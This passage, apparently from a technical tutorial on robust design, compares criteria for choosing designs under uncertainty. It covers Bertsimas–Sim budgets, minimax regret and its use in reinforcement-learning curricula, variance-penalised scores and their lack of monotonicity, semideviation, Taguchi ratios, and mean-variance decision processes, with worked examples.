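Ben-Tal and colleagues also use PILOT4 to argue for describing uncertainty with sets rather than probabilities. Its true weights are fixed numbers, measured imperfectly. We might know how measurements scatter around a true value, but the designer needs a distribution of true values given the measurements. They doubt that such a distribution makes sense for one particular problem, and think an interval around each measurement is all we can justify. A Bayesian would disagree and start from a prior distribution, though choosing a good one for hundreds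 of weights would be hard.

### The budget and the price

Full protection assumes that every number is wrong at once, by the maximum amount and in the most damaging direction. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim (2004) proposed a set that limits the total error. Scale each error so that it lies between −1 and 1, call the scaled errors $\zeta_1,\dots,\zeta_L$, and require

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}|\zeta_j|\le\Gamma.$$

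$\Gamma$ is the budget of uncertainty. The designer plans for nominal conditions at $\Gamma=0$ and has full protection at $\Gamma=L$. With $\Gamma=10$, the opponent can push ten of the uncertain parameters to their limits, or more of them part of the way.

Suppose a lorry carries $L = 200$ crates with a nominal weight of 20 kg each, and each crate may be up to 2 kg heavier or lighter. Full protection means leaving 400 kg of capacity unused, while a budget of $\Gamma = 43$ means leaving 86 kg. If the errors are independent and average zero, the chance of overloading is at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2L)}$, a bound that Wei quotes. This is just under 1% here, so about a fifth of the full reserve is enough for 99% confidence.

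This saving depends on having many errors that can offset one another. With ten crates, the same guarantee needs a budget of about 9.6, which is almost full protection. The guarantee also fails if the errors are not independent. If someone weighed all 200 crates on the same faulty scale, the crates may all be 2 kg heavier than recorded.

The price of robustness is the performance that a designer gives up for protection. In the table of four designs, choosing C raises the nominal loss by 4 compared with A and the average loss by 1.4 compared with B. Bertsimas and Sim tested their budget on a loading problem with 200 items whose weights could be off by 10%. Full protection reduced the value of the best load by 5.5%, whereas a budget that kept the chance of overloading below about 0.6% reduced it by only 1.5%. In the investment example of Bertsimas and colleagues, a budget set also produced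 the steadiest portfolios, whose results hardly changed even when the returns were off by up to 5%.

*On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues, 2025) calculated the price for a distillation column that separates methanol from methyl formate. Engineers must fix the column's height, diameter and heat exchangers in advance, but they can adjust the heating and the reflux (the share of condensed vapour returned to the column) during operation. The load, the feed composition and a thermodynamic factor were uncertain. Combining low, middle and high values of these and adding the planned conditions gave 28 scenarios.

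Schwientek and colleagues tested five designs that were optimal for the planned conditions, each with a different balance of capital and operating costs. Even with the best adjustments, these designs could not meet the requirements in 7 to 15 of the 28 scenarios. They then looked for designs that met the requirements in all 28. The cheapest of these cost about 14% more to build than the cheapest nominal design, or about 49% more if the operators could not adjust anything.

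The price of robustness was measured as the extra operating cost under the planned conditions, compared with a nominal design of similar balance. For columns with high capital costs, this price was zero, because the operators could adjust the robust column to run as cheaply as the nominal one. For cheaper columns, adjustment could not fully make up for the different design. The price therefore depends on how much the designer has already spent and on what can still change later.

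### Where the set ends

An unbounded disturbance can make the worst-case loss of every design infinite. Kruisselbrink notes that the worst-case criterion can fail to rank designs even when losses are bounded. If errors in the design variables can be of any size, any intended design can lead to any realised design, so all intended designs have the same worst case.

Ignoring disturbances beyond some cut-off makes the worst-case loss finite, but the choice of cut-off can decide which design ranks higher. Let $z$ be the size of a normally distributed disturbance, measured in standard deviations. Suppose that one design has a loss of $5+z^2$ and another has a loss of $12+2z$. With a cut-off at three standard deviations, the worst losses are 14 and 18, so the first design is better. With a cut-off at six, they are 41 and 24, so the second is better. The ranking reverses because of disturbances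 larger than three standard deviations, which happen only about 0.3% of the time.

Choosing the uncertainty set takes judgement even when disturbances are naturally bounded. In Kruisselbrink's example, if engineers design for errors of up to 0.5 but the errors reach 0.6, the minimax design just below 3.5 can cross the jump, and its worst-case loss rises from 1.04 to 1.99. The design at 5 would have been safer, with a worst-case loss of 1.70. Minimax designs are often right beside a danger that the set just excludes, because the last bit of performance is available there.

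Hauser, Krishnamurthy and Tütüncü (2013), in *Relative Robust Portfolio Optimization*, observe that the literature gives no clear guidelines for constructing uncertainty sets. Ben-Tal and colleagues treat the set as the cases for which the designer accepts responsibility, so the guarantee covers everything in the set and nothing outside it. A designer who wants a safety margin can enlarge the set, much as bridge engineers make bars 30 to 50% thicker than their calculations require. Probabilities are less convenient for this because they must add up to one, so raising the probability of some scenarios lowers that of others.

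This describes a safety standard fairly well, where a regulator specifies the loads and a manufacturer's product has to withstand them. It is less useful to someone who has to define the uncertainty set themselves, though they can solve the problem for several sets and see whether the chosen design changes.

### When one scenario decides

If C's losses of 4 in the middle of the table were 0, its worst case would still be 5. If its loss at $d=2$ were 9.1, D would be the better design by this criterion, even though D has a loss of 9 under every disturbance. The worst case depends only on the largest loss, so improvements elsewhere do not affect it. Hauser and colleagues report that modellers often worry, with good reason, about the influence of extreme scenarios on the final decision.

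Considering only the worst case is appropriate for some losses. If a loss above the limit means the bridge collapses, extra strength in mild weather is worth little. Ben-Tal and colleagues also give the example of a pension, where a guarantee that holds for most people may not reassure any particular person. But if a loss of 9.1 is only slightly worse than 9, a designer who chooses D gives up much better performance in other scenarios for a tiny improvement in the worst case. The designer can avoid this by also counting the other scenarios, either with a criterion between the average and the worst case or by treating average loss as a separate objective.

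The same problem arises with ties, but is easier to correct. Suppose a fifth design, E, has a loss of 5 under every disturbance. Its worst case equals C's, although C has a lower loss under three disturbances and the same loss under the other two. An algorithm that minimises only the worst case may return either design.

Iancu and Trichakis proposed a stricter requirement in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (2014). A design with the lowest worst-case loss is Pareto-robust if no other design does at least as well under every disturbance in the set and better under at least one. C meets this requirement and E does not.

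Wei describes a simple way to find a Pareto-robust design for linear problems. The first step finds the lowest possible worst-case loss. Among the designs that achieve it, the second step picks one that minimises the loss under a single disturbance in the interior of the set, usually the planned conditions. If another design never did worse than the chosen one and somewhere did better, it would also have a lower loss at the interior point, and the second step would not have picked the chosen one. This is because the difference between two linear losses can't be zero at an interior point unless it is zero everywhere or changes sign. The second step is no harder than the first, so there is little reason to skip it. *Pareto Efficiency in Nonlinear Robust Optimization* studies such designs for a class of nonlinear problems.

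Adjustable problems need more care. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues, 2020) gives a simplified example from radiotherapy. Two parts of a tumour each need a dose of between 50 and 60 units, but the doctors learn the exact requirements only halfway through treatment. They give both parts the same dose, in two stages of 20 to 40 units each. Healthy tissue receives a fixed fraction of the total dose, so the loss is proportional to that total.

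In the worst case the total is 60, whatever the first dose. If both parts turn out to need only 50, a first dose of 25 lets the doctors stop at 50, but a first dose of 35 commits them to at least 55 because the second dose can't be less than 20. Starting with 35 is never better than starting with 25, but a calculation that fixes both doses in advance gives a total of 60 in every scenario, so all first doses look equally good.

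### Regret

Now suppose we add a sixth disturbance to the table, $d=3$, a disaster in which every design fails, with a loss of 99 for A and 100 for B, C and D. The worst-case ranking now puts A first because its loss there is 1% lower, and A's poor results at $d=-2$ and $d=2$ no longer affect the ranking.

Minimax regret avoids this by comparing each loss with the lowest loss that any available design could have had under the same disturbance:

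$$R(x,d)=f(x,d)-\min_{x'}f(x',d).$$

The designer then minimises the maximum regret, $\max_{d\in\mathcal{U}}R(x,d)$. In the original table, the lowest losses under the five disturbances are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 5. Subtracting them gives:

| Design | d = −2 | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
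| D | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 9 |

C has the lowest maximum regret. Adding the disaster does not change any of the maximum regrets, because the regret at $d=3$ is 0 for A and 1 for the others, well below their existing maxima.

Subtracting the best achievable loss in each scenario can change how designs rank by worst case, but not how they rank by expectation. A design's expected regret is its expected loss minus the average of the best achievable losses across scenarios. That average is the same for every design, so expected regret and expected loss give the same ranking.

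Regret can also separate designs that the Pareto test can't. In *Uncertainty Preferences in Robust Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty*, Bomze and Gabl (2022) give the example of a traveller choosing among three roads, which cost 3 to 4, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5. The first two have the same worst case, and either could turn out cheaper. If the first road costs 4, the second may cost only 2, a regret of 2. If the second costs 4, the others cost at least 3, so its regret is at most 1.

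Regret suits people whose results others will judge with hindsight. Hauser and colleagues give the example of investment managers, whose pay often depends on how they do relative to competitors. These managers may not mind losing money in a crash that hits everyone, but they do mind falling far behind. Regret is harder to compute than worst-case loss because the minimax problem has two nested optimisations, and regret adds a third to find the best achievable loss for each disturbance. The third is easy with a short list of scenarios, because the designer can solve for the best loss in each one beforehand. For general sets, the regret problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large instances quickly.

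A more basic objection is that regret depends on which alternatives are available. Suppose another option, F, becomes available, with a loss of −2 (a gain) at $d=-2$ and a loss of 20 under the other four disturbances. F's maximum regret is 20, so the designer will not choose it. But F lowers the best achievable loss at $d=-2$ from 1 to −2, which raises C's maximum regret from 4 to 7. B's stays at 6 because it occurs at $d=2$. The designer therefore switches from C to B, although neither option's losses have changed.

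This property, which worst-case loss and expected loss don't have, makes regret easy to manipulate. Someone who wants B to win only has to add F to the list. A defender of regret can reply that F shows what was possible at $d=-2$, and that a manager whose competitor chose F would look worse there. This seems convincing when such a competitor exists. But if the designer cares only about the loss itself, it is hard to see why an option that nobody will use should matter, and the designer should at least limit the comparison to designs that someone might seriously choose.

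### Choosing training environments

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, use regret to choose what the agent practises on. In unsupervised environment design, a "teacher" program generates practice environments, called levels, for a "student" agent. A level might be a particular maze. If the teacher picks levels at random, a method called domain randomisation, the student learns to minimise its average loss over them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats domain randomisation as the special case in which the teacher assigns every level the same value.

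A teacher that instead maximises the student's loss can wall off the exit. No student can solve the maze, so the loss is as high as possible and the student learns nothing. This is the disaster at $d=3$ again, except that here an opponent is actually searching for it. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so a teacher that maximises regret gains nothing by building one.

To calculate regret exactly, the teacher would need to know the best possible result on every level. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the results of a second agent, the antagonist, instead. According to *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), PAIRED runs both agents several times on each level and estimates regret by comparing the antagonist's best result with the student's average. The teacher therefore favours levels that the antagonist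 can solve and the student can't yet. The method's theoretical appeal, according to *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), is that the student should converge to a policy with the lowest maximum regret. However, that result concerns true regret. If a level is solvable but neither agent has solved it, its estimated regret is zero, and the teacher passes over it.

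Later methods drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the student's own experience. One estimate, positive value loss, averages how far the student's results exceed its own predictions over an episode, ignoring any shortfalls (*TRACED*, 2025). Another uses the student's best result so far in place of the best possible result. Both are weak on hard levels, because a student that has never come close to a solution has no evidence that one exists. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. Their own estimate did better in their experiments.

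*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* selects levels by "learnability" instead of regret. Learnability is highest for levels that the student solves sometimes but not reliably. A common score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the student solves the level, and it peaks at $p = 1/2$. This score is easy to estimate by running the student a few times, but it ranks levels differently from regret. On a level that a perfect agent would always solve, the student's pass-or-fail regret is $1-p$, which is largest when the student always fails and the learnability score is zero. A teacher that uses learnability therefore picks levels on which the student can make progress now, but loses the guarantee about the student's largest regret.

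## Variance and variance-penalised scores

Variance measures how much a design's losses differ from one another, whereas the average and the worst case measure how high they are. Below, $\mu(x)$ is the mean loss of design $x$, $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of its loss, with each disturbance weighted by its probability, and $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation.

Some designers minimise the variance alone. Others minimise a variance-penalised score, $\mu(x)+\lambda\sigma^2(x)$, with a chosen weight $\lambda$, or add a multiple of the standard deviation instead, $\mu(x)+k\sigma(x)$. All three approaches are called robust design, but the criteria behave differently. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes measures of deviation, which describe how far a cost is from being constant, from measures of risk, which replace an uncertain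 cost with a single number. Variance alone is a measure of deviation, so it does not indicate whether the losses are high or low. The two sums are meant as measures of risk.

### The units of the weight

If losses are in dollars, their variance is in squared dollars, so the weight $\lambda$ in $\mu+\lambda\sigma^2$ must be in units of "per dollar", while the weight $k$ in $\mu+k\sigma$ has no units. Converting the losses to cents multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by 100 but the variance by 10,000. The ranking by $\mu+k\sigma$ stays the same, but a designer who uses $\mu+\lambda\sigma^2$ has to divide $\lambda$ by 100 to keep the old ranking. Augustin and Marzouk (2017), in *A trust-region method for derivative-free nonlinear constrained stochastic optimization*, apply separate scaling constants to the mean and the variance, in addition to the weight that expresses the designer's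 priorities.

A weight that looks extreme can therefore be quite mild. *Rapid Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Under Parametric and Turbulence Model Uncertainty* (Jofre and Doostan, 2021) designs a wing section for low drag with a minimum lift. The flight conditions vary over a tenfold range of Reynolds number (which combines speed, size and viscosity), and the simulation uses one of five equally likely turbulence models. The paper designs one wing section for a single condition and three with different values of $\lambda$, then tests all four on the same hundred random cases.

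| Design | Mean drag coefficient | Variance | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single condition | 0.018 | 0.000020 | 25% |
| $\lambda=0$ | 0.011 | 0.000019 | 39% |
| $\lambda=10$ | 0.012 | 0.0000041 | 17% |
| $\lambda=100$ | 0.013 | 0.0000011 | 8% |

Even at $\lambda=100$, the penalty adds only 0.00011 to the final design's mean drag of 0.013, because drag coefficients are small and their squares are tiny. Compared with optimising the average alone, this weight cut the variance by about 94% and raised mean drag from 0.011 to 0.013.

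### Small disturbances and flat designs

For a small error $\delta$ in the design variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, the loss is approximately $f(x)+\delta f'(x)$. The first term is constant and the second has variance

$$\sigma^2(x)\approx s^2 f'(x)^2.$$

The variance depends mainly on the slope, which does not appear in the average. For $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=3$ with normally distributed errors and $s=0.1$, the average loss is 9.01, barely above the nominal 9, while the standard deviation is 0.6. Adding $k$ standard deviations to the average gives roughly $f(x)+ks|f'(x)|$, which has the same form as the worst-case formula for small errors. The section on criteria between the average and the worst case explains this connection.

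Where the slope is zero, the variance comes from the curvature. With normal errors it is about $\tfrac12s^4f''(x)^2$, which is much smaller than the variance where the slope is not zero. This holds at both minima and maxima, because squaring removes the sign of the curvature.

Minimising variance alone therefore favours regions where the loss is flat, whether or not it is low. Kruisselbrink's two-pit loss has a plateau to the right of both pits. With errors of up to 0.5, a design aimed at $x=9$ has a loss of 2 whatever the error, so its variance is practically zero. The three designs compared earlier, in the two pits and on the gentle slope, have a lower loss than this under every error but a higher variance.

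### Monotonicity

Adding the mean to the score seems to solve this problem, since a high plateau now counts against a design. For the table of four designs, the variance-penalised scores are:

| Design | Score | Lowest score when |
|---|---|---|
| A | $8.4+27.44\lambda$ | never |
| B | $3+16\lambda$ | $\lambda$ below about 0.089 |
| C | $4.4+0.24\lambda$ | $\lambda$ between about 0.089 and 19.2 |
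| D | $9$ | $\lambda$ above about 19.2 |

Switching from B to C is reasonable because C has a slightly higher mean and much steadier losses, but switching from C to D is not, because D is worse under every disturbance.

A criterion is monotone if it never ranks a design below one whose loss is at least as high under every disturbance. In symbols, if $f(x,d)\le f(x',d)$ for every $d$, then $x$ must not have a higher score than $x'$. Expected loss and worst-case loss are monotone. The variance-penalised score isn't, as C and D show. Neither is the mean plus $k$ standard deviations, which ranks D ahead of C once $k$ exceeds about 9.4. C's score is then above 9, although its loss is never above 5. Rockafellar shows that a design's score can't exceed its worst loss if the criterion is monotone and gives a constant loss its own value, because the design can't then score worse than one that always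 has that worst loss.

Weights much smaller than 9.4 standard deviations, a value nobody is likely to choose, cause the same problem. Rockafellar and Royset compare two designs under two equally likely conditions. Both have a loss of 0 under one condition. Under the other, the first has a loss of −2 and the second a loss of −1, so the first is at least as good in both cases. With $k=2$, however, the first design's score is $-1+2\times1=1$ and the second's is $-\tfrac12+2\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12$, so the second ranks higher because lower scores are better.

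In fact no positive weight is safe. Take a design whose loss is always the same, and suppose that an engineer finds a change that lowers the loss by $g$ with probability $p$ and never raises it. The mean falls by $pg$, and the variance rises from 0 to $g^2p(1-p)$. The variance-penalised score gets worse whenever

$$\lambda g(1-p)>1,$$

which is true of any large enough improvement that isn't certain. With the standard deviation, the size of the improvement cancels and the score gets worse whenever $p<k^2/(1+k^2)$. At $k=2$ the score counts any improvement with a probability below 80% as a deterioration, and at $k=0.1$ any with a probability below about 1%.

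For example, suppose D's loss under the planned conditions fell from 9 to 0 and its other losses stayed at 9. Its mean would fall to 7.2 and its variance would rise to 12.96. For any $\lambda$ above 0.14, the improved D would rank below the original on the penalised score.

The lack of monotonicity also makes the search harder because, as Rockafellar warns, it can destroy convexity (roughly, the property that the loss has a single valley). Suppose the loss is 0 under one of two equally likely conditions and $x^2-1$ under the other. The design $x=0$ is at least as good as any other under both conditions. With $k=2$, however, its score is $\tfrac12$, a peak between two valleys at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, where the score is 0. An optimiser that starts near $x=0$ and moves downhill will therefore move away from the best design.

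### Long tails and semideviation

A loss below the mean adds as much to the variance as one equally far above it. Design B has four losses of 1 and one of 11, and a new design, G, has four losses of 5 and one of −5. Both have a mean of 3 and a variance of 16, so both penalised scores rank them equally at every weight, even though B's rare result is a loss of 11 and G's is a gain of 5. Rockafellar and Royset illustrate the same problem with two cost curves that have equal mean and variance, one of which allows much higher costs.

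Semideviation repairs this by counting only losses above the mean:

$$\sigma_+(x)=\sqrt{\int \max\big(0,\,f(x,d)-\mu(x)\big)^2\,p(d)\,\mathrm{d}d}.$$

It is 3.58 for B and 1.79 for G, so $\mu+c\,\sigma_+$ ranks G ahead for any positive weight $c$.

This criterion is also monotone as long as $c$ is at most 1. Suppose that design $x$ never has a higher loss than $x'$, and let $m\ge0$ be the difference between their means. Whenever the loss of $x$ exceeds its mean by some amount, the loss of $x'$ exceeds its mean by at least that amount minus $m$, so the semideviation of $x$ is at most $m$ larger than that of $x'$. The mean of $x$ is lower by $m$, so $x$ can't score higher than $x'$ when the weight is 1 or less. At a weight of 1, the improved D scores 8.8 with the semideviation, an improvement on 9, but 10.8 with the standard deviation.

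The limit on the weight matters because a semideviation weight above about 12 ranks D above C again. The square root also matters, because adding the squared semideviation with a weight of 1 gives the improved D a score of 9.8, so the improvement again counts as a deterioration. Minimising the semideviation without the mean still selects D, because semideviation measures only deviation.

Another fix is to penalise the excess over a fixed limit $t$ instead of over the mean, using the average of $\max(0,f-t)^2$. This squared excess never decreases as $f$ increases, so the score stays monotone at any non-negative weight, but the designer has to choose $t$.

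### Markowitz's case and expected utility

The mean-variance criterion is popular despite these faults. Markowitz originally adopted it because it favours diversification. An investor who divides money equally among $n$ independent assets, all with the same expected return and variance $v$, keeps the expected return and cuts the variance to $v/n$. If every pair of assets has correlation $\rho$, the variance falls only to $\rho v+(1-\rho)v/n$, so the criterion also favours assets that don't rise and fall together.

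The criterion agrees exactly with expected utility in two well-known cases. One is a quadratic scale. If the designer rescales each loss $f$ to $f+bf^2$ before averaging, the average is

$$\mu+b(\sigma^2+\mu^2),$$

which depends only on the mean and variance. The other is normally distributed outcomes, where the mean and variance determine the whole distribution. Monotonicity can't fail there if the losses of the designs are jointly normal. The difference between two such losses is also normal, and a normal quantity that is never negative has to be constant, so the two designs have the same variance.

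*A General Mean-Variance Approximation to Expected Utility for Short Holding Periods* (2009) gives objections to both cases. There is little evidence that returns on securities are normally distributed, and quadratic utility implies that beyond some level of wealth, more money makes a person worse off. On the loss scale above, this happens when a gain exceeds $1/(2b)$. People with quadratic utility would also become more afraid of a given bet as they got richer, which seems backwards.

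Economists still disagree about how much it matters that mean-variance choices can depart from expected utility. According to *Elementary proof that mean-variance implies quadratic utility*, expected utility fully justifies the mean-variance criterion if and only if utility is quadratic. Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, disputes the common claim that users of the criterion must assume normal returns or quadratic utility. He considers it enough that, for many different cautious investors, a careful choice among the portfolios with the lowest variance for their expected return should come close to maximising expected utility. The two positions are compatible, since the first concerns exact agreement with expected utility and the second concerns a good approximation to it.

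How good the approximation is depends on the size of the risk. For an investor with logarithmic utility whose wealth is multiplied by a random factor with mean $m$ and variance $v$, it is

$$\mathrm{E}[\ln W]\approx\ln m-\frac{v}{2m^2}.$$

For a coin toss that adds 15% or takes 10%, this approximation gives 0.01726, against an exact value of 0.01720. For the larger gamble from the section on expected performance, which adds 50% or takes 40%, it gives −0.043 against an exact −0.053. Mean and variance summarise many modest risks well, but they are a poor summary of ruin, because even a small chance of losing everything makes the exact value minus infinity while the approximation stays finite.

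### Taguchi's ratios

Taguchi's work concerned products with a target, such as a coating that should be 10 micrometres thick. If $Y$ is the thickness and $T$ the target, his loss is $(Y-T)^2$. When $Y$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the expected loss is

$$(m-T)^2+v.$$

The variance here is that of the thickness, not of the loss, and its weight is exactly 1, so nobody has to choose it. The criterion is monotone because it is an ordinary expected loss.

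León, Shoemaker and Kacker (1987) point out in *Performance Measures Independent of Adjustment* that, in practice, Taguchi chose settings by maximising signal-to-noise ratios. When $Y$ has a target value, the usual ratio is $10\log_{10}(m^2/v)$. When $Y$ should be as small as possible, it is $-10\log_{10}$ of the average of $Y^2$. A comment on their paper, *Performance-Measures Independent of Adjustment – Discussion*, agrees that maximising the ratio minimises expected loss only under certain assumptions about the loss and how the product works.

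A short calculation shows what the target ratio needs. Suppose that the engineer can correct the thickness afterwards with a control that multiplies it, errors included, by any factor $a$. The expected loss is then $(am-T)^2+a^2v$, and at the best $a$ it equals

$$\frac{T^2}{1+m^2/v}.$$

A higher $m^2/v$ always gives a lower loss, so the ratio ranks settings correctly. If the control instead adds a constant to the thickness, the engineer can remove all of the error in the mean. The remaining loss is then $v$, so the ratio no longer ranks settings correctly.

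For example, suppose one setting produces coatings with a mean thickness of 20 micrometres and a standard deviation of 2, and another produces a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Their ratios are 20 and 14 decibels. If the target is 10 and a control multiplies the thickness, the lowest expected loss is 0.99 for the first setting and 3.85 for the second, so the first is better. If the control instead adds to the thickness, the lowest expected losses are 4 and 1, so the second is better.

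A ratio can also hide which of its parts has changed. In Jofre and Doostan's table, the wing designed for a single condition has a smaller standard deviation relative to its mean than the one with $\lambda=0$. The target ratio would therefore rank it higher, although its mean drag is over 60% higher and its variance is slightly higher. Taguchi's ratio for quantities that should be small avoids this ranking error. Training slides from NIST, the US standards institute, advise that analysing the mean and standard deviation themselves is often more informative.

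### When variation is itself a fault

The objections based on monotonicity assume that the loss includes everything the designer cares about, but in manufacturing it often doesn't. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a process that deposits material on components. The manufacturer mainly wants to deposit as much as possible, but also wants the components to be alike. If the loss is minus the amount deposited, an unusually thick layer counts as a good result, even though the component may not fit the part next to it.

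An engineer can reasonably penalise variance here, because the variation has a real cost that the loss omits. If the engineer can state that cost, say as the price of scrapping parts outside a tolerance band, the cleanest solution is to add it to the loss and take the average. Often the cost is unknown at the design stage, because it depends on customers or on other parts that don't exist yet. Variance is then a useful measure of quality, and the engineer can keep it as a separate objective, which a later section discusses. The weight on variance should still be small enough to avoid choosing a design like D.

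### Decisions in sequence

A controller that acts repeatedly, such as one that reorders stock for a warehouse, accumulates loss over many steps. To minimise expected loss, a designer can work backwards, finding the best action for each situation at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. This method, dynamic programming, works because expected losses add across steps, so losses already incurred don't affect which action is best now.

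Variance doesn't break down this way. If $L$ is the total loss and $H$ is everything that has happened so far, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(L)=\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(L\mid H)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[L\mid H]\big).$$

The first term is the average uncertainty still to come, and dynamic programming could handle it. The second is how much the expected total varies between histories. The effect of an action after one history therefore depends on what the controller would have done after the others.

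An example adapted from Mannor and Tsitsiklis has two steps. The loss in the first step is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller chooses a loss of 0 or 1 in the second. Always choosing 0 gives a total of 0 or 1, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The controller could instead choose 1 only when the first loss was 0, so that the total is always 1. For any $\lambda$ above 2, this second policy has the better penalised score, even though it adds a loss after a good first step just to keep the total steady. But after a first loss of 0, nothing uncertain remains, so a designer who recalculated the score at that point would regret the policy and choose 0 instead.

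Finding the best policy is hard in general. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy keeps the mean and variance within given limits, even when the variance limit is zero. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, and turns it into a control problem. With probability one half, the process ends at once with a total of 0. Otherwise it visits one state for each number, where the controller must add or subtract that number. The variance is zero only if the total is also 0 in the second case, which requires an equal split.

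For policies that can take past losses into account, there are algorithms whose running time grows with the size of the numbers involved, not just with their number of digits. These are practical if the losses are small whole numbers. For policies that depend only on the time and the current state, the problem is hard even with small numbers, so such algorithms seem unlikely to exist.

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, found a way to use dynamic programming after all. The variance is the smallest value of $\mathrm{E}[(L-m)^2]$ over all numbers $m$, and the smallest value occurs when $m$ is the mean. For a fixed guess $m$, minimising

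$$\mathrm{E}\big[L+\lambda(L-m)^2\big]$$

is an ordinary expected-loss problem, provided that the controller keeps track of its accumulated loss. Their algorithm solves this problem, replaces $m$ with the mean of the resulting policy, and repeats until nothing changes.

The result can depend on the first guess. In the two-step example with $\lambda=3$, starting from $m=0.5$ leads to the policy that always chooses 0, which has a score of 1.25. Its mean is also 0.5, so the algorithm stops. Starting from $m=1$ leads to the steady policy, which has a better score of 1. Xia and Yu prove that the algorithm reaches a local optimum, and give a condition under which this is also the global optimum. Portfolio selection over several periods meets this condition. In their experiments, the algorithm found the global optimum for portfolio selection and queue control, but only local optima for inventory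 management.

They also prove that a policy minimising the penalised score never needs to choose at random. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that randomising can lower the mean loss when there is a hard limit on variance. Suppose one option has a certain loss of 0 and another has a loss with mean −1 and variance 1. If the variance may not exceed 0.5, a controller that doesn't randomise has to take the first option. Randomly taking the second option 29% of the time lowers the mean loss to −0.29 and stays within the limit.

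### Learning with a variance penalty

In many problems the designer doesn't know the probabilities and has to learn a policy from experience. An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the total reward to expect from each action (the critic). Earlier variance-penalised versions trained a second critic to estimate the variance. In *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) replace this second critic with statistics from the training process. One version measures how much the critic's estimates have varied around their running averages. The other trains ten copies of the critic on random halves of the experience and uses the spread of their estimates. Some language-model training similarly penalises disagreement between reward models (see the later section on rewards).

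Both statistics measure how unsettled an estimate is rather than how variable the reward is. Panda and colleagues prove that their methods converge, but the proof requires only that the penalty is bounded. They acknowledge that the resulting policy may differ from any that would be selected using the true variance.

The first test was a 12-by-12 grid with a goal worth 50 and a region in the middle where rewards were random but no lower on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to avoid it. With Q-learning, a simpler learning method, a penalty weight of 0.1 cut the variance of the total reward by 83%, from about 3,000 to about 500, with little change in the mean. In a continuous version of the task, the actor-critic methods cut the variance by 40 to 50%, about as much as the earlier two-critic method did.

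The second test was a simulated production line for superconducting wire, in which the agent adjusts the current and voltage of a heater. Panda and colleagues fitted the simulator to 58,240 sensor readings from a real line. The quality measure is the critical current, the most that the wire can carry without resistance. They added noise that increased near the limits of the heater settings and after rapid adjustments, so a cautious policy had something to avoid. The version based on running averages gave these results, where higher currents and rewards are better:

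| Weight | Mean critical current (amperes) | Standard deviation of current late in the run | Standard deviation of total reward | Mean reward in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 | 55.4 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 332.7 | 28.2 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 14.1 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 | 9.6 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 21.3 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

A penalty weight of 0.01 made the current 74% steadier and lowered its mean by 6.3%. The steadier current is a large gain for a manufacturer whose wire has to meet a specification, but the policy has run only in a simulator with noise that Panda and colleagues designed.

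The paper describes a weight of 1 as worse for both the mean and the spread. In its own figures, however, no other weight beats it on both, and it has the best average over the worst tenth of runs, despite a larger spread than the two weights below it. If a method minimised the true penalised score exactly, raising the weight could never raise the variance, so the larger spread must come from incomplete learning or from the difference between the statistic that the method penalises and the variance of the reward.

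## Tolerance to disturbance

A designer who can't justify a particular weight on variance may still know how large a loss is acceptable. For example, a bracket might fit its housing only if it bends by less than 2 millimetres, whatever load it carries. The designer can then fix the acceptable loss and look for the design that stays within that limit under the largest disturbances.

If the limit is $q$, the tolerance of design $x$ is the largest disturbance it can take without exceeding that limit:

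$$r_q(x)=\max\{\,r\ge0:\ f(x,d)\le q\ \text{ for every } d \text{ with } |d|\le r\,\}.$$

A design whose nominal loss is already above $q$ has no tolerance and drops out. In the table of four designs, the tolerances are:

| Limit | A | B | C | D | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | none | none | A |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none | none | B |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | none | C |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | C or D |

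With a limit of 0, the criterion selects A, although A tolerates no disturbance, because the other designs exceed the limit even under the planned conditions. The criterion is monotone, so D never has a higher tolerance than C. C and D tie at a limit of 9, so a designer with a generous limit needs a second criterion, such as average loss, to choose between them.

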